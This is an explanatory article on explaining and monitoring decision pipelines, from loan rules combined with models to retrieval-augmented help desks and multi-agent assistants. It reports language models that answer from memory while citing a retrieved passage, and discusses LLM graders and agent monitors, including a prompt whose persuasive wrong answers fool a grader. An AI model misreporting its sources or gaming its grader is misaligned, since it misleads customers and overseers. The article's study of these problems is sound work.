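Suppose a bank approves a loan if the applicant's scaled income is at least 0.4 and a model's output is at least 0.5. An applicant has an income of 0.7 and an output of 0.55. Each condition's score is 1 minus the distance between the value and its threshold. Income is 0.3 above its threshold and the output is 0.05 above, so the conditions score 0.7 and 0.95. KernelSHAP attributes 25% of the model's output to income and 75% to debt.

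| Input | Own condition | Through the model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.70 | 0.95 × 25% = 0.24 | 0.94 |
| Debt | None | 0.95 × 75% = 0.71 | 0.71 |

Income ranks first because it matters both directly and through the model. An explanation of the model alone would have put debt first.

### SMACE, SHAP and LIME on the same decisions

Lopardo and colleagues began their evaluation with a rule that has three conditions and no models. The inputs were random numbers between 0 and 1, and the case they explained failed two of the conditions.

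| Condition | Value | SMACE | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First input at most 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.9 | −0.08 | −0.21 |
| Second input at least 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.08 | −0.21 |
| Third input at least 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

They criticise SHAP and LIME for giving the first two inputs equal weight even though the first is much closer to its threshold. But failing either condition is enough to fail the rule, so neither input is more responsible than the other. Exact Shapley values would also be equal here, at about −0.09 each.

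LIME's error was clearer in another case. The first input missed its threshold by 0.01, and the other two passed by exactly meeting theirs. LIME gave the third input a weight of −0.20 even though it had passed. SHAP gave the first input −0.29 and the other two small positive values.

The evaluation then added two models to the rule. For inputs *a*, *b* and *c*, the first model outputs *b* + 2*c*, which must be at least 1, and the second outputs 700*a* − 500*b* + 1,000*c*, which must be at most 600. The rule keeps its conditions on *a* and *b* but has none directly on *c*. For the case in the table, the outputs are 0.9 and 770, and all four conditions fail. SMACE gives *c* a score of −0.54, while SHAP and LIME give it slightly positive scores.

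The case can pass without a change to *c*. If *a* moves to 0.5, *b* moves to 0.6 and *c* stays at 0.4, the outputs become 1.4 and 450, and every condition holds. Lopardo and colleagues nevertheless consider the negative score correct, and say that an input with a negative score must change before the case can pass. The score is wrong because SMACE removes the signs in step 3. Because *c* is below its average of 0.5, it lowers the second model's output by 100 compared with an average case. This reduction brings the output closer to the limit, but SMACE counts it against the case.

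In a larger test, Lopardo and colleagues took 100 cases from each of three more realistic systems, all of which had failed a rule. They randomly shifted the inputs that each method had scored as negative and measured how often the case then passed. SMACE did best in a system for choosing cancer treatment, which had 30 numerical inputs and one model. It did about as well as SHAP in fraud detection, and no method was clearly better for phone-company offers. The test used the failed cases closest to the threshold, so it doesn't show how the methods compare on cases that failed by a wide margin.

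### Where SMACE's assumptions fail

SMACE assumes that every condition in a rule is numerical and involves a single feature, and that no model uses another model's output. The loan pipeline violates the last assumption, because the bank's risk model uses the fraud and credit scores. SMACE could show the applicant only how much those scores mattered. Lopardo and colleagues suggest extending the method by passing the weights back through successive models. The generalised rescale rule for chained models could do this, but with the same errors for individual applicants.

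Other ordinary lending rules also cause problems. A rule that refuses applicants who live abroad gives no distance to measure, because an applicant either lives abroad or doesn't. A rule that limits repayments to a third of income involves two features. The bank could use their ratio as a single feature, but it would then have to divide the ratio's score between repayments and income.

The scaling can also make scores almost meaningless. Suppose the income threshold is 20,000, one applicant earns 21,000 and another 90,000. If incomes in the training data range from 0 to 200,000, their scores are 0.995 and 0.65. If the data also include one person who earns 10 million, the scores become 0.9999 and 0.993, so both incomes appear very close to the threshold.

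### Whether closeness is importance

In the worked case, the applicant had to meet both conditions, so they were equally necessary for approval. SMACE scores the model's condition higher because the applicant passed it more narrowly. If the output had been 0.95 instead of 0.55, debt's total would have fallen from 0.71 to 0.41, even though the case for approval would have been stronger. The totals measure how easily a decision could have gone the other way, not how much each input contributed. A loan officer may want that measure when checking borderline approvals.

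For a refusal, SMACE ranks highest the conditions that the applicant came closest to meeting. If an applicant has a fraud score of 99 against a limit of 70, and an estimated risk of 10.1% against a limit of 10%, SMACE ranks the risk above the fraud score. By contrast, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on US credit notices, allows a lender to report the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average. Applied to these two conditions, that approach would rank the fraud score first.

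Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, argue that reporting near misses helps people plan another application, while reporting large deficiencies shows them what counted most heavily against them. A person who hears only about a near miss may never learn about a more serious problem.

The closest change also may not be the easiest one to make. Barocas and colleagues point out that one lender's data might make $5,000 of income equivalent to an extra year in a job, while a competitor's might make it $10,000. Neither figure shows which change is easier for a particular applicant.

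### What would have to change

A counterfactual shows more directly what to change, but it has to concern the decision, not only the model's prediction. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) defines a counterfactual explanation as a set of inputs that changes the decision when all of them are changed, but not when only some are.

The numbers in one of their examples could describe how a bank flags card payments. Suppose a payment scores 1 point for being abroad and 1 for being at an unusual shop, and each of these adds another 10 if the amount is large. The bank flags any payment that scores at least 1. For a payment with all three features, the score is 22 and the Shapley values are 6, 6 and 10. The large amount has the highest Shapley value but no effect on the decision, because the other two features are enough to flag the payment.

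Even when Shapley values are calculated for the decision itself, they may not show which changes would reverse it. Fernández-Loría and colleagues simulated a lender that refuses anyone with an estimated default risk above 23%. For one refused applicant, they considered only loan amount and income, and each had a Shapley value of 0.5. Changing either one to its average would have reversed the refusal. When they lowered the limit by 2.5 percentage points, both had to change, but the Shapley values were still 0.5 each.

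The same definition works when a decision depends on several models. In another of their studies, a charity multiplies one model's estimate of the chance that a household will donate by another model's estimate of the amount. It then writes to the 5% of households with the highest results. For one household, the average size of past gifts had a negative attribution in the amount model but appeared in all six counterfactual explanations they found for the charity's decision to write.

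For a bank, the task is to find the least costly change that gets the application through the complete pipeline:

$$\min_{x'}\;c(x,x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad D(x')=\text{approval}$$

Here *x* is the original application, *x′* is the changed one, *c* is the cost of the change, and *D* includes every transformation, model and rule. Suppose the bank refuses applicants with a fraud score above 70 or an estimated risk above 10%, approves the rest if their risk is below 6%, and sends the others to a loan officer. One applicant fails both tests, partly because of a mistyped address.

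| Change to the application | Fraud score | Estimated risk | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 12% | Refusal |
| Income rises to 48,000 | 74 | 9.5% | Refusal |
| Address corrected | 30 | 10.5% | Refusal |
| Both changes | 30 | 8% | Review by an officer |
| Both changes, and card balance paid off | 30 | 5% | Approval |

Based on the risk model alone, the advice to the applicant would be to earn more. A higher income would bring the estimated risk below 10%, but the fraud rule would still lead to a refusal. Correcting the address also lowers the estimated risk, because the risk model uses the fraud score. A search that treated the two tests separately would therefore overestimate the income needed.

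The bank must also decide whether "success" means approval or only a review, since these require different changes. Searching for the best change can take a lot of computation. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) reports that the types of explanation it covers are generally intractable to compute, except in restricted settings such as yes/no inputs.

### Advice that leads to another refusal

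*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) studies the same failure in systems that consist only of rules. In one example, a family applies for US public housing with assets above the limit and a home it could live in. Either fact alone disqualifies the family. A language model wrote a correct explanation that mentioned only the assets. If the family reduces its assets and applies again, the home will still disqualify it.

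Here, a reason is a set of facts that are enough for a refusal whatever the other facts are, and none of them can be left out. Advice can work only if it changes at least one fact in every reason. In the loan table, the address is one reason, and the income and card balance belong to another, so changing only one of these reasons can't help.

Arunkumar V checked every possible combination of facts in seven rule systems taken from computer access control and US benefits. In six of them, when a refusal had at least two reasons, acting on only one failed to reverse the refusal at least 96% of the time. In the seventh, all the reasons shared a fact, so acting on any one of them was enough. Because the percentages give every combination equal weight, they don't show how often real applicants face this problem. A lender that adds several models would have more possible reasons for refusal, but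 Arunkumar V didn't test such systems.

In the three benefit systems, applicants could do nothing to reverse between 45% and 86% of refusals with several reasons, because some facts can't reasonably change. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) shows that attributions can hide this. Its example is a model that predicts default for everyone aged 60 or over, regardless of savings. An attribution method could still list savings among the reasons for an older applicant's refusal.

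Cheon and colleagues propose scoring each feature by the share of its possible changes that would lead to approval. In their example, a 24-year-old applicant has three loans and no guarantor. The model would approve the application with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Adding a guarantor always leads to approval, so it scores 1, while age scores 0 because the applicant can't change it. If every feature scores 0, either nothing will help or the applicant needs to change several things at once. A bank could calculate these scores for its whole pipeline, since they require only the final decision for each altered application.

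The loan numbers also show that going beyond the advice can backfire. An applicant with three loans who is told "reduce your loans to two" but pays off two, leaving one, would be refused again. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) warns that people naturally infer more from a counterfactual than a complex model supports. *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals* (2022) recommends giving the applicant a rule under which the model always refuses. This avoids promising approval, but it doesn't tell the applicant how to get it.

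Following advice can also change something the advice didn't mention. Barocas and colleagues give the example of an applicant who finds a better-paid job because a lender recommended a higher income. The new job resets the length of employment, which the lender also considers, so the application may fail again. The advice can also go out of date if the lender tightens a rule while the applicant is following it. To make its advice reliable, the lender would have to honour the old rules for a stated period.

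### Early refusals and the order of checks

If the bank checks age first, it can refuse a 20-year-old without buying any scores or running the risk model. The age rule alone then explains the refusal. Running the risk model afterwards and reporting its attributions would give the applicant reasons that had no effect on the decision.

Similarly, under the CFPB's commentary, a lender that automatically refuses an applicant because of one factor, such as a bankruptcy, must disclose that factor. When a lender combines a scoring system with human judgement, it must give reasons from the stage the applicant failed. An applicant who passes the scoring stage but is then refused by a person must be told what that person considered, even if the score used the same facts.

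An accurate explanation of an early refusal can still be poor advice. The 20-year-old may wait a year, apply again and be refused because of missed payments that were already on record. The bank could find such obstacles by running the remaining checks, but it would have to pay for two scores it doesn't need for the decision. It could then give the applicant the actual reason for the refusal and list the other obstacles separately.

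The order of the rules can also determine which reason the bank records. If an applicant fails both the fraud and risk tests, and the software stops at the first failure, swapping the two rules changes the recorded reason without changing the decision. A bank that compares reasons for refusal over time could mistake the effect of the swap for a change in its applicants.

The order of the checks can even affect how much an applicant has to change. *Sequential Strategic Screening* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2023) considers a person with two features, *a* and *b*, both starting at 0. One check requires 4*b* − 3*a* to be at least 1, and the other requires *a* to be at least 1. To pass both at once, the person has to raise both features to 1, a straight-line distance of √2, or about 1.41.

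If the checks happen one after the other, the person can raise *b* to 0.25, pass the first check, and then raise *a* to 1. The total distance is only 1.25, although the person would now fail the first check. If the order is reversed, the shortest distance is again 1.41. The 1.25 route is possible only if people can change their details between checks, for example between a mortgage pre-approval and the final decision. When advising applicants, the lender should therefore say whether it will repeat the earlier checks.

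Rules can also come after a model. *Interpretable Hybrid Machine Learning Models Using FOLD-R++ and Answer Set Programming* (2025) learns rules from medical data and uses them to correct a model's predictions when the model is uncertain. An explanation of a decision from such a system first has to show whether a rule replaced the model's prediction.

### Decisions passed to a person

A loan officer reviews the application in the loan table whose risk falls to 8%. The bank can calculate that a risk below 6% would have avoided the review, but not what would have persuaded the officer. That would require having the officer review thousands of altered versions of the application, which isn't possible.

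If the officer refuses an application whose score falls in such a "gray band", the CFPB's commentary requires reasons from both the scoring system and the human assessment. The human reasons must be factors that the officer actually reviewed. A bank that stores only "refused after review" can't supply them later.

The trace should therefore include why the pipeline referred the case, what the officer saw, any recommendation the software made, and the officer's reasons. This matters most when the officer overrides a recommendation, because the model's attributions then explain the opposite of the officer's decision. Even when the officer agrees with the software, the bank may not know whether the officer assessed the application independently or accepted the 8%.

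## Pipelines built on language models

Suppose the bank adds a help desk to its website. A search component finds passages in the bank's documents, and a language model writes an answer from them, so the help desk is a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) pipeline. The bank also adds an assistant that follows up on missing paperwork. The assistant is an agent because it plans its own steps and calls tools such as the document archive.

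Most intermediate outputs in these pipelines are text. A schema can check that an income is a positive number, but not that a search query is sensible. Drift tests for numeric columns don't apply directly either, since two summaries with the same meaning may share few words.

The assistant's path also varies from case to case. It may close one case in six steps and the next in a hundred, using different tools each time, whereas every loan application follows the same route. An engineer can't compare today's step 4 with last week's, because the two may do unrelated things.

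Finally, several components often share one model. The calls that plan the work, word the search and check the result may all go to the same language model with different instructions. An update to that model changes all of them at once. If the model learned a wrong legal deadline in training, the checking call will probably approve a plan based on that deadline.

### Retrieval errors and generation errors

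The help desk can give a wrong answer because the search missed the right passage or because the model misused the passage after the search found it. To tell which happened, the bank needs test questions with known answers, and someone has to mark the passage that answers each one.

| | Questions | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right passage retrieved | 800 | 720 (90%) | 80 |
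| Right passage missing | 200 | 40 (20%) | 160 |
| Total | 1,000 | 760 (76%) | 240 |

Two thirds of the wrong answers, 160 in all, follow a failed search. Perfect retrieval wouldn't fix all of them, because the model still gets 10% of answers wrong when it has the right passage. Accuracy would rise to 90%, a gain of 14 percentage points. If the model instead made perfect use of the passages it already gets, the bank would have 840 correct answers, or 84%, a gain of 8 points. Doing both would gain 24 points, 2 more than the separate gains combined, because 20 of the questions need both repairs.

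The 90% figure assumes that the 200 questions are as easy as the other 800 once the model has the right passage. They may be harder, since an oddly worded question is difficult both to match to a passage and to answer. The bank can check by pasting the right passages into the prompt for those 200 questions and rerunning the model. Nushi and colleagues made the same kind of substitution with photo captions.

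For the 40 correct answers without the right passage, the model must have guessed, pieced the answer together from other passages, or remembered it from training. It presumably did the same for some of the other 800 questions, so the 720 correct answers there don't show that it used the passage every time. If the bank changes its early repayment fee, answers from memory will become wrong even if the search finds the new fee table.

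### Finding the passages behind an answer

An engineer can test whether a passage influenced an answer by removing it and running the model again. This works badly when passages repeat each other. Suppose two passages both give the early repayment fee as 1%. The model gives that answer with probability 95% with both passages, 94% with only one of them, and 10% with neither. Removing either passage alone lowers the probability by only 1 point, although together they raise it by 85 points.

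ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues introduced in 2024, removes random sets of sources instead. After each removal, it measures how likely the model still is to write the original answer. It then fits a simple model with one weight per source, keeping most weights at zero. The method resembles LIME but uses pieces of text instead of the columns of a loan application. A plain linear fit to the four probabilities in the example would give each passage 42.5 points, which is also its Shapley value.

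*Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) reviews several later methods. AttriBoT reduces the computation needed to remove sources one at a time. ARC-JSD removes sentences and measures how far the model's whole next-token probability distribution shifts. SelfCite trains the model to cite better by rewarding a citation if the answer becomes less likely without the cited text and stays likely with that text alone.

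### Citations the model writes itself

Many RAG systems instruct the model to add citations to its answer. The model generates these citations just as it generates the answer, so it can answer from memory and then cite a passage that happens to agree. A customer who follows the citation finds the right fee and has no reason to suspect that the model answered from memory.

Abbas and colleagues measured how often this happens in six small open models, using 800 questions with five retrieved passages each. When a number, typically a year, appeared in both the model's answer and the passages, they replaced it throughout the passages with a false one and asked the question again. A model that gave the false number had relied on the passages, and one that repeated the original number had relied on memory.

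The share of answers from memory ranged from 1.2% for the smallest model to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. Within the Qwen2.5 family, it rose from 1.2% at 0.5 billion parameters to 13.3% at 14 billion. For the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory included a citation, about the same as for answers from the passages.

These percentages depend on how implausible the false year is. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share was 4.6% when the false year was off by 2 to 5 years and 16.3% when it was off by 120 to 200. A model may have used the original passage and rejected the edited one only because its year was implausible, so the test mainly shows which source a model follows when the two conflict. In about a quarter of its cases, the largest Qwen model gave the passage's year but added the real one and warned that the source looked wrong, which is what a bank would want.

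Companies often check citations with an entailment model, which estimates whether a passage supports a claim. In this experiment, entailment models did no better than chance at distinguishing answers given from memory from other answers. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to the model picking a passage that agrees with its memory. That explanation fits ordinary use, but not their own test, where the edits had removed the original year from every passage. For the 7-billion-parameter model, none of the 35 passages cited for answers from memory contained the year in the answer, compared with 96.5% of those cited for other answers. Searching each passage for that year would have separated the two groups almost perfectly, so the entailment models were failing at the simpler task of checking whether the passage supported the answer. In ordinary use, where memory and passage agree, even a perfect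 support check couldn't show which one the model had used.

ContextCite did no better, with an AUROC of 0.507 on the same model. AUROC is the chance that a method ranks a random positive case, here an answer from memory, above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The most successful measures averaged 0.79 and compared the model's predictions with and without the passages at the exact token where the number appears. But they detect whether a model could have answered without the passages more than they detect what it relied on. The 7-billion-parameter model could have produced 220 of the answers without any passages, yet it followed the edited passage in 191 of those cases. At best, 45% of the answers these measures flagged as coming from memory did so.

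The bank can learn whether its help desk follows its documents without a live detector, by changing the fee in a test copy of the documents and checking whether the answers change. It could also use the design of *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026), which runs each question once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. A citation that appears both times is poor evidence that the model used the document.

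### The decisive error in an agent's run

Because an agent's path varies, fault attribution looks for the step that went wrong. Most research looks for the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have saved the run. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) define it as

$$i^*=\min\{\,i : Z(\tilde\tau^{(i)})=0\,\}$$

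Here τ̃ with the index *i* is the run that would have followed if step *i* had been correct, and *Z* is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one.

People can disagree about how to apply this definition, even though it looks exact. Suppose the bank's assistant has to confirm that an applicant currently earns 3,000 a month, and it splits the work across several calls to the model.

| Step | Role | Action |
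|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Asks for "the applicant's payslip" without giving a date |
| 2 | Searcher | Returns a payslip from two years ago |
| 3 | Reader | Correctly reads 2,400 from the payslip |
| 4 | Checker | Approves the figure without looking at the date |
| 5 | Writer | Reports a current income of 2,400 |

Correcting step 1, 2 or 4 would have made the run succeed. The decisive error is step 1 if a vague request counts as a mistake, and step 2 otherwise. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) would choose step 4, because it holds a checker responsible for any recoverable mistake the checker was supposed to catch. LongRCA, a benchmark described in *CoLFA* (2026), attributes the failure to an instruction if the instruction already contains the error, and to the recipient if the recipient departs from a sound instruction. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow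 of Success* (2026) marks every step that contributed instead of choosing one.

### From Who&When to full traces

In 2025, Zhang, Yin and colleagues introduced Who&When, a benchmark that measures how well methods find the decisive error in a failed run. It contains 184 failed runs on web research and reasoning questions, each labeled with the responsible agent and the decisive step that experts agreed on. In 126 of the runs, a program called CaptainAgent had assembled a team of agents for the task. The other 58 came mainly from Magentic-One, a team with fixed roles. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCFA*, put the average length at about 9 steps for the CaptainAgent runs and 52 for the rest, so the two groups are called the short and the long runs below.

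The original study gave a language model the whole log at once, one step at a time, or in halves to narrow the search. Naagarajan and Streif (2026) report in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* that the study's best accuracy in identifying the responsible step was 25.5% on one set of runs and 8.8% on the other. Identifying the responsible agent was easier because a run has few agents and many steps.

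Who&When records what each agent wrote but not what it received. If an agent reports a wrong date, it may have misread a web page or received only half of it, and the output looks the same either way. Chen, Wang and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of the Who&When runs, a developer couldn't reliably find the fault from the outputs alone.

TraceElephant is a benchmark of 220 failed runs of CaptainAgent, Magentic-One and SWE-Agent, a system that repairs software. It includes each step's prompt and other inputs, the tool logs, the system's configuration, and a working copy of the system that can be re-run. A language model then searched the traces for the decisive step and was given the correct answer to the task.

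| Available information | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| Full trace and re-running | 67% | 33% |

Removing only the inputs lowered step accuracy from 30% to 19%, so the inputs account for most of the benefit. This is a strong reason to record prompts, which OpenTelemetry's conventions leave out by default. Re-running added 3 percentage points, a difference of about seven runs. When the correct answer was not available, as in most live use, accuracy on full traces was 26%.

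Early mistakes were the hardest to find in the Magentic-One runs. The method located 8% of the decisive steps that fell in the first third of a run and 52% of those in the last third. Chen, Wang and colleagues suggest that a bad plan may have no visible effect until much later, while a late failure often leaves a clear contradiction in the log.

### Newer methods and their scores

*StepFinder* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to find the faulty step in a log, instead of asking a large model to reason about it. An embedding model turns each step's text and agent name into numbers, and the network processes the sequence in both directions and gives every step an error score. The training data were about 4,200 failed runs written by a language model, each with a known mistake. StepFinder takes 0.6 seconds on a short run, compared with 2.9 for the fastest prompting method.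 Its three highest-scoring steps include the right one in about 60% of short runs and 30% of long ones, which could greatly reduce how much of the log an engineer has to read.

Liao and colleagues trace how an error spreads. Their method, EMFA, uses GPT-4o in five stages:

1. Find the step where the failure became visible.
2. Work out which earlier steps supplied the information that each step used.
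3. Follow the failure back through these links, and look separately for loops in which agents keep repeating the same unsuccessful attempt.
4. Choose up to four candidate steps.
5. Judge which repair would have saved the run.

The loops matter most in short runs, where leaving them out lowered accuracy from 50% to 33%. Wang and colleagues also build a graph of how steps depend on each other, then estimate how much each correction would improve the final answer. Their method, DCFA, takes the correct answer as input.

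*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) examines whether models lack the ability to find the decisive step or fail to express what they have already computed. The researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probe found 48% of the decisive steps in short runs, compared with 14% for the best prompt. The researchers also identified attention heads, small units inside the model, that tend to focus on the faulty step. Feeding those heads' majority vote into the heads that write the answer, a technique they call grafting, raised the model's own accuracy to 30%.

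The gap between the probe and the prompted model may be smaller than it looks. The probe was trained on labelled runs of the same benchmark, so it could have learned where in a run the labels tend to occur, while the prompted model had no such training. Zheng and colleagues compare the probe only with prompting. A probe given only each step's position would have been a useful further comparison.

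The same study tested several recent commercial models with ordinary prompts. The table compares the step-level results on Who&When.

| Method | Model | Test runs | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StepFinder | Small trained network | 126 and 58 | 29.6% | 23.0% |
| EMFA | GPT-4o | 126 and 58 | 50.0% | 32.8% |
| DCFA | DeepSeek-R1 671B | 126 and 58 | 53.2% | 22.4% |
| DCFA | GPT-5 | 126 and 58 | 47.6% | 24.1% |
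| Plain prompting | GPT-5.6 Terra | Probably 63 and 28 | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Plain prompting | Claude Opus 4.8 | Probably 63 and 28 | 46.0% | 39.3% |

EMFA has the best result in this table on the complete benchmark when methods are not given the correct answer. Plain prompting of newer models does about as well, which suggests that better models have contributed at least as much as better methods. But the percentages for those models are consistent with test sets of only 63 and 28 runs. If so, 39.3% is 11 of 28 runs, and the true figure could lie anywhere between about 24% and 58%. Differences between methods can also depend on very few runs. EMFA's lead of 3.45 points over the previous best method on long runs is a difference of two runs.

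*ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher step accuracy, 63.3%, for a trained model on a different collection of runs, the TracerTraj benchmark. StepFinder scored 52.7% on the same benchmark, far more than on Who&When, so neither result shows how well ASCon would do on Who&When.

Trained methods need labelled failures, which *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes as costly and often ambiguous. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, avoid labels by comparing two versions of the same model, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after it. Their score for an action is proportional to

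$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(a\mid s)}$$

where each π is the probability of action *a* in situation *s*. An action that training made less likely gets a low score and is a candidate for the error. The method came close to the step accuracy of one trained specifically for fault attribution, but it needs access to both versions of the model, and companies that sell commercial models rarely provide that.

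### How far to trust the labels

The labels limit how well a method can score, and people don't fully agree on them. Before discussion, TraceElephant's annotators reached an agreement of 0.72 on the responsible agent and 0.64 on the step, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For *ReCast* (2026), three leading language models each labelled the root cause in 1,496 failed runs. All three agreed on 766 runs and only two agreed on 346, while the remaining 384 went to manual review. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes keeping such disagreements in the benchmark as information about the failure. That seems sensible for cases like the payslip, where the engineer could usefully fix any of three steps.

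Many runs contain several errors. Naagarajan and Streif found that 81% of the 143 traces in another benchmark, TRAIL, have more than one marked error, with an average of four. Sometimes no early correction is enough. Wang and colleagues describe a run in which one agent retrieved incomplete definitions of a programming language's operators, another passed them on unchecked, and a third made up a solution. They judged that fixing either of the earlier steps would only have reduced the problem, and chose the made-up solution because correcting it had the largest effect. This rule differs from choosing the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed.

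Labels can also follow a pattern that a method can exploit without reading the run. Naagarajan and Streif studied customer-service agents that often gave up too early. When that happens, the label falls on the point where the agent gave up. In three of their test sets, a rule that always names the last step was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time, and it beat every method they tried on those sets. Labels in Who&When are less predictable, and naming the last step is right for 12% of the long runs, which is still better than the original study's 8.8%. The newer methods in the table clearly beat this rule.

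Naagarajan and Streif also replayed 596 failed runs to find a point of no return, a step after which even the correct actions couldn't reach the goal. Only 66 runs, or 11%, had one. This test is stricter than the usual definition, since correcting the step where an agent gave up could still save the run. Still, the result shows that the single labelled step is often a convention.

### Whether the correction would have worked

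Calling an error decisive means claiming that the run would have succeeded if that error had been corrected. Few studies test this by correcting the error and re-running the agent. Who&When relies on experts' judgement, and EMFA and DCFA use a language model to predict how the corrected run would go. Re-running an agent is harder than replaying a loan decision, because some of its actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

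Even a successful re-run can mislead, because the agent may avoid its mistake by luck. Suppose the decisive error is at step 10, and the agent makes that error in 70% of attempts. An engineer corrects each of the nine earlier steps in turn and re-runs the later steps once after each correction. None of these corrections helps, but each re-run still has a 30% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁹, or 96%, so the engineer would almost certainly blame an earlier, harmless step. The engineer has to repeat each re-run many times and compare its success rate with that of re-runs from the same point without the correction.

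The benchmarks may also be out of date. Who&When's longest runs have about 130 steps, and its agents used models from 2025 or earlier. Newer agents may fail in different ways. In the replays by Naagarajan and Streif, the share of failures with a point of no return ranged from 0% to 35% across agents on the same airline tasks, and was 87% for GPT-4.1 on a telecoms benchmark. The benchmark labels have been public since 2025, so recent models may have seen some of them in training, which would inflate their scores. A company would learn more from labelling 50 of its own recent failures than from a small difference in Who&When scores.

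### Language models as graders

Fault attribution requires knowing that a run failed. A company that can't pay people to check thousands of answers a day can use a language model to grade them. The model receives the question, the answer, instructions on what counts as correct and often the retrieved passages, and returns a verdict or a score. Naagarajan and Streif describe this as the most common way to monitor agents in live use.

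The share of answers that pass isn't the accuracy, because the grader makes mistakes in both directions. Let *p* be the true accuracy, *a* the share of right answers that the grader passes, and *b* the share of wrong answers that it passes. The measured pass rate *m* is then

$$m=a\,p+b\,(1-p),\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{m-b}{a-b}$$

The table applies this to the help desk.

| Situation | True accuracy | Right answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Measured pass rate |
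|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 76% | 95% | 30% | 79.4% |
| Search gets worse | 66% | 95% | 30% | 72.9% |
| Grader becomes stricter | 76% | 90% | 30% | 75.6% |
| New prompt gives more persuasive answers | 72% | 95% | 60% | 85.2% |

A real fall of 10 points appears as a fall of only 6.5, and an update to the grader looks like a fault in the help desk. The case in the last row is the most harmful. If the bank chooses between prompts by their pass rates, it will pick the one that gives more wrong answers, because the grader rates the wording of those answers more highly.

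The bank can estimate *a* and *b* by having people check a few hundred graded answers. At launch, the formula then gives (79.4 − 30)/(95 − 30), or 76%. Regrading a fixed set of answers after every update would show whether the grader had become stricter. That set contains none of the new answers, so people also have to check some of those to detect the problem with the persuasive prompt. A grader built on the same model as the help desk needs particular care, since it may accept the errors that the model tends to make.

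A grader also needs access to whatever determines success. Naagarajan and Streif had a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model judge 660 customer-service runs, of which 596 had failed. It labeled 99% of the 660 runs as failures. That would make it right about 90% of the time, but only because 90% of the runs had failed. When they ranked the runs by the model's estimated probability of failure, the AUROC was 0.43, no better than chance. A failed run could end as politely as a successful one, and success depended on the final state of a database that the grader couldn't see.

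This test used one model with one prompt, but Naagarajan and Streif cite a wider test by Advani (2026) on a related benchmark, where none of the combinations of five graders and five prompting strategies exceeded 0.65. For the bank's assistant, a short program that checks whether the right payslip reached the applicant's file would probably be more reliable than a grader reading the conversation.

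Naagarajan and Streif got better results from the agent's internal activations. They measured how far each step's activations were from those in known successful runs and scored each run by its most unusual step. This score reached an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.72 for counting the steps. The method requires access to the model's internals, which a bank that rents its model doesn't have.

Even this detector would raise mostly false alarms if failures were rare. If 50 of every 1,000 runs failed, a threshold that flags 10% of successful runs would flag about 32 failures and 95 successes. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend using such a monitor to decide which runs people should review first. The bank needs a separate random sample to estimate accuracy, because the reviewed runs are the ones the monitor scored as most suspicious.

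## What present tools cover and what they leave out

A bank that wants to monitor and explain its loan pipeline will probably start with existing software, much of which attaches to one model at a time. Klaise and colleagues described the basic design in 2020 for models that run behind an endpoint, a web address that other programs send requests to.

### Two endpoints and a stream of copies

In Klaise and colleagues' design, the model has a prediction endpoint and the explainer has a separate explanation endpoint. When the bank sends an application to the explanation endpoint, the explainer queries the prediction endpoint with altered copies of it. The design works with any explanation method that needs only a model's outputs. These queries can slow the processing of live applications, so the explainer can query a duplicate of the model instead.

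For monitoring, the serving software sends a copy of each request and response to an event broker, a program that forwards messages to other programs. Drift and outlier detectors process these copies separately, so a slow detector doesn't delay the response to an applicant. Another endpoint accepts labels as they arrive and updates the accuracy figures. These figures depend on all earlier labels, so if the bank runs several copies of this component to handle heavy traffic, their totals may differ.

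The explainer stores the address of a single model. If that is the bank's risk model, the explanation stops at the credit score. The detectors also receive only that model's inputs and outputs. To cover the whole pipeline, the bank would have to set up an explainer and detectors for every component it runs and match the records itself.

### Platforms that run several models as a graph

KServe, an open-source platform for running models, can link several of them in a graph. KServe's *Inference Graph* describes four kinds of node:

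- A Sequence runs its steps in order.
- An Ensemble runs its steps at the same time and combines their responses.
- A Switch checks a list of conditions and runs the first step whose condition holds.
- A Splitter divides the traffic between several targets in fixed proportions, for example to compare two versions of a model.

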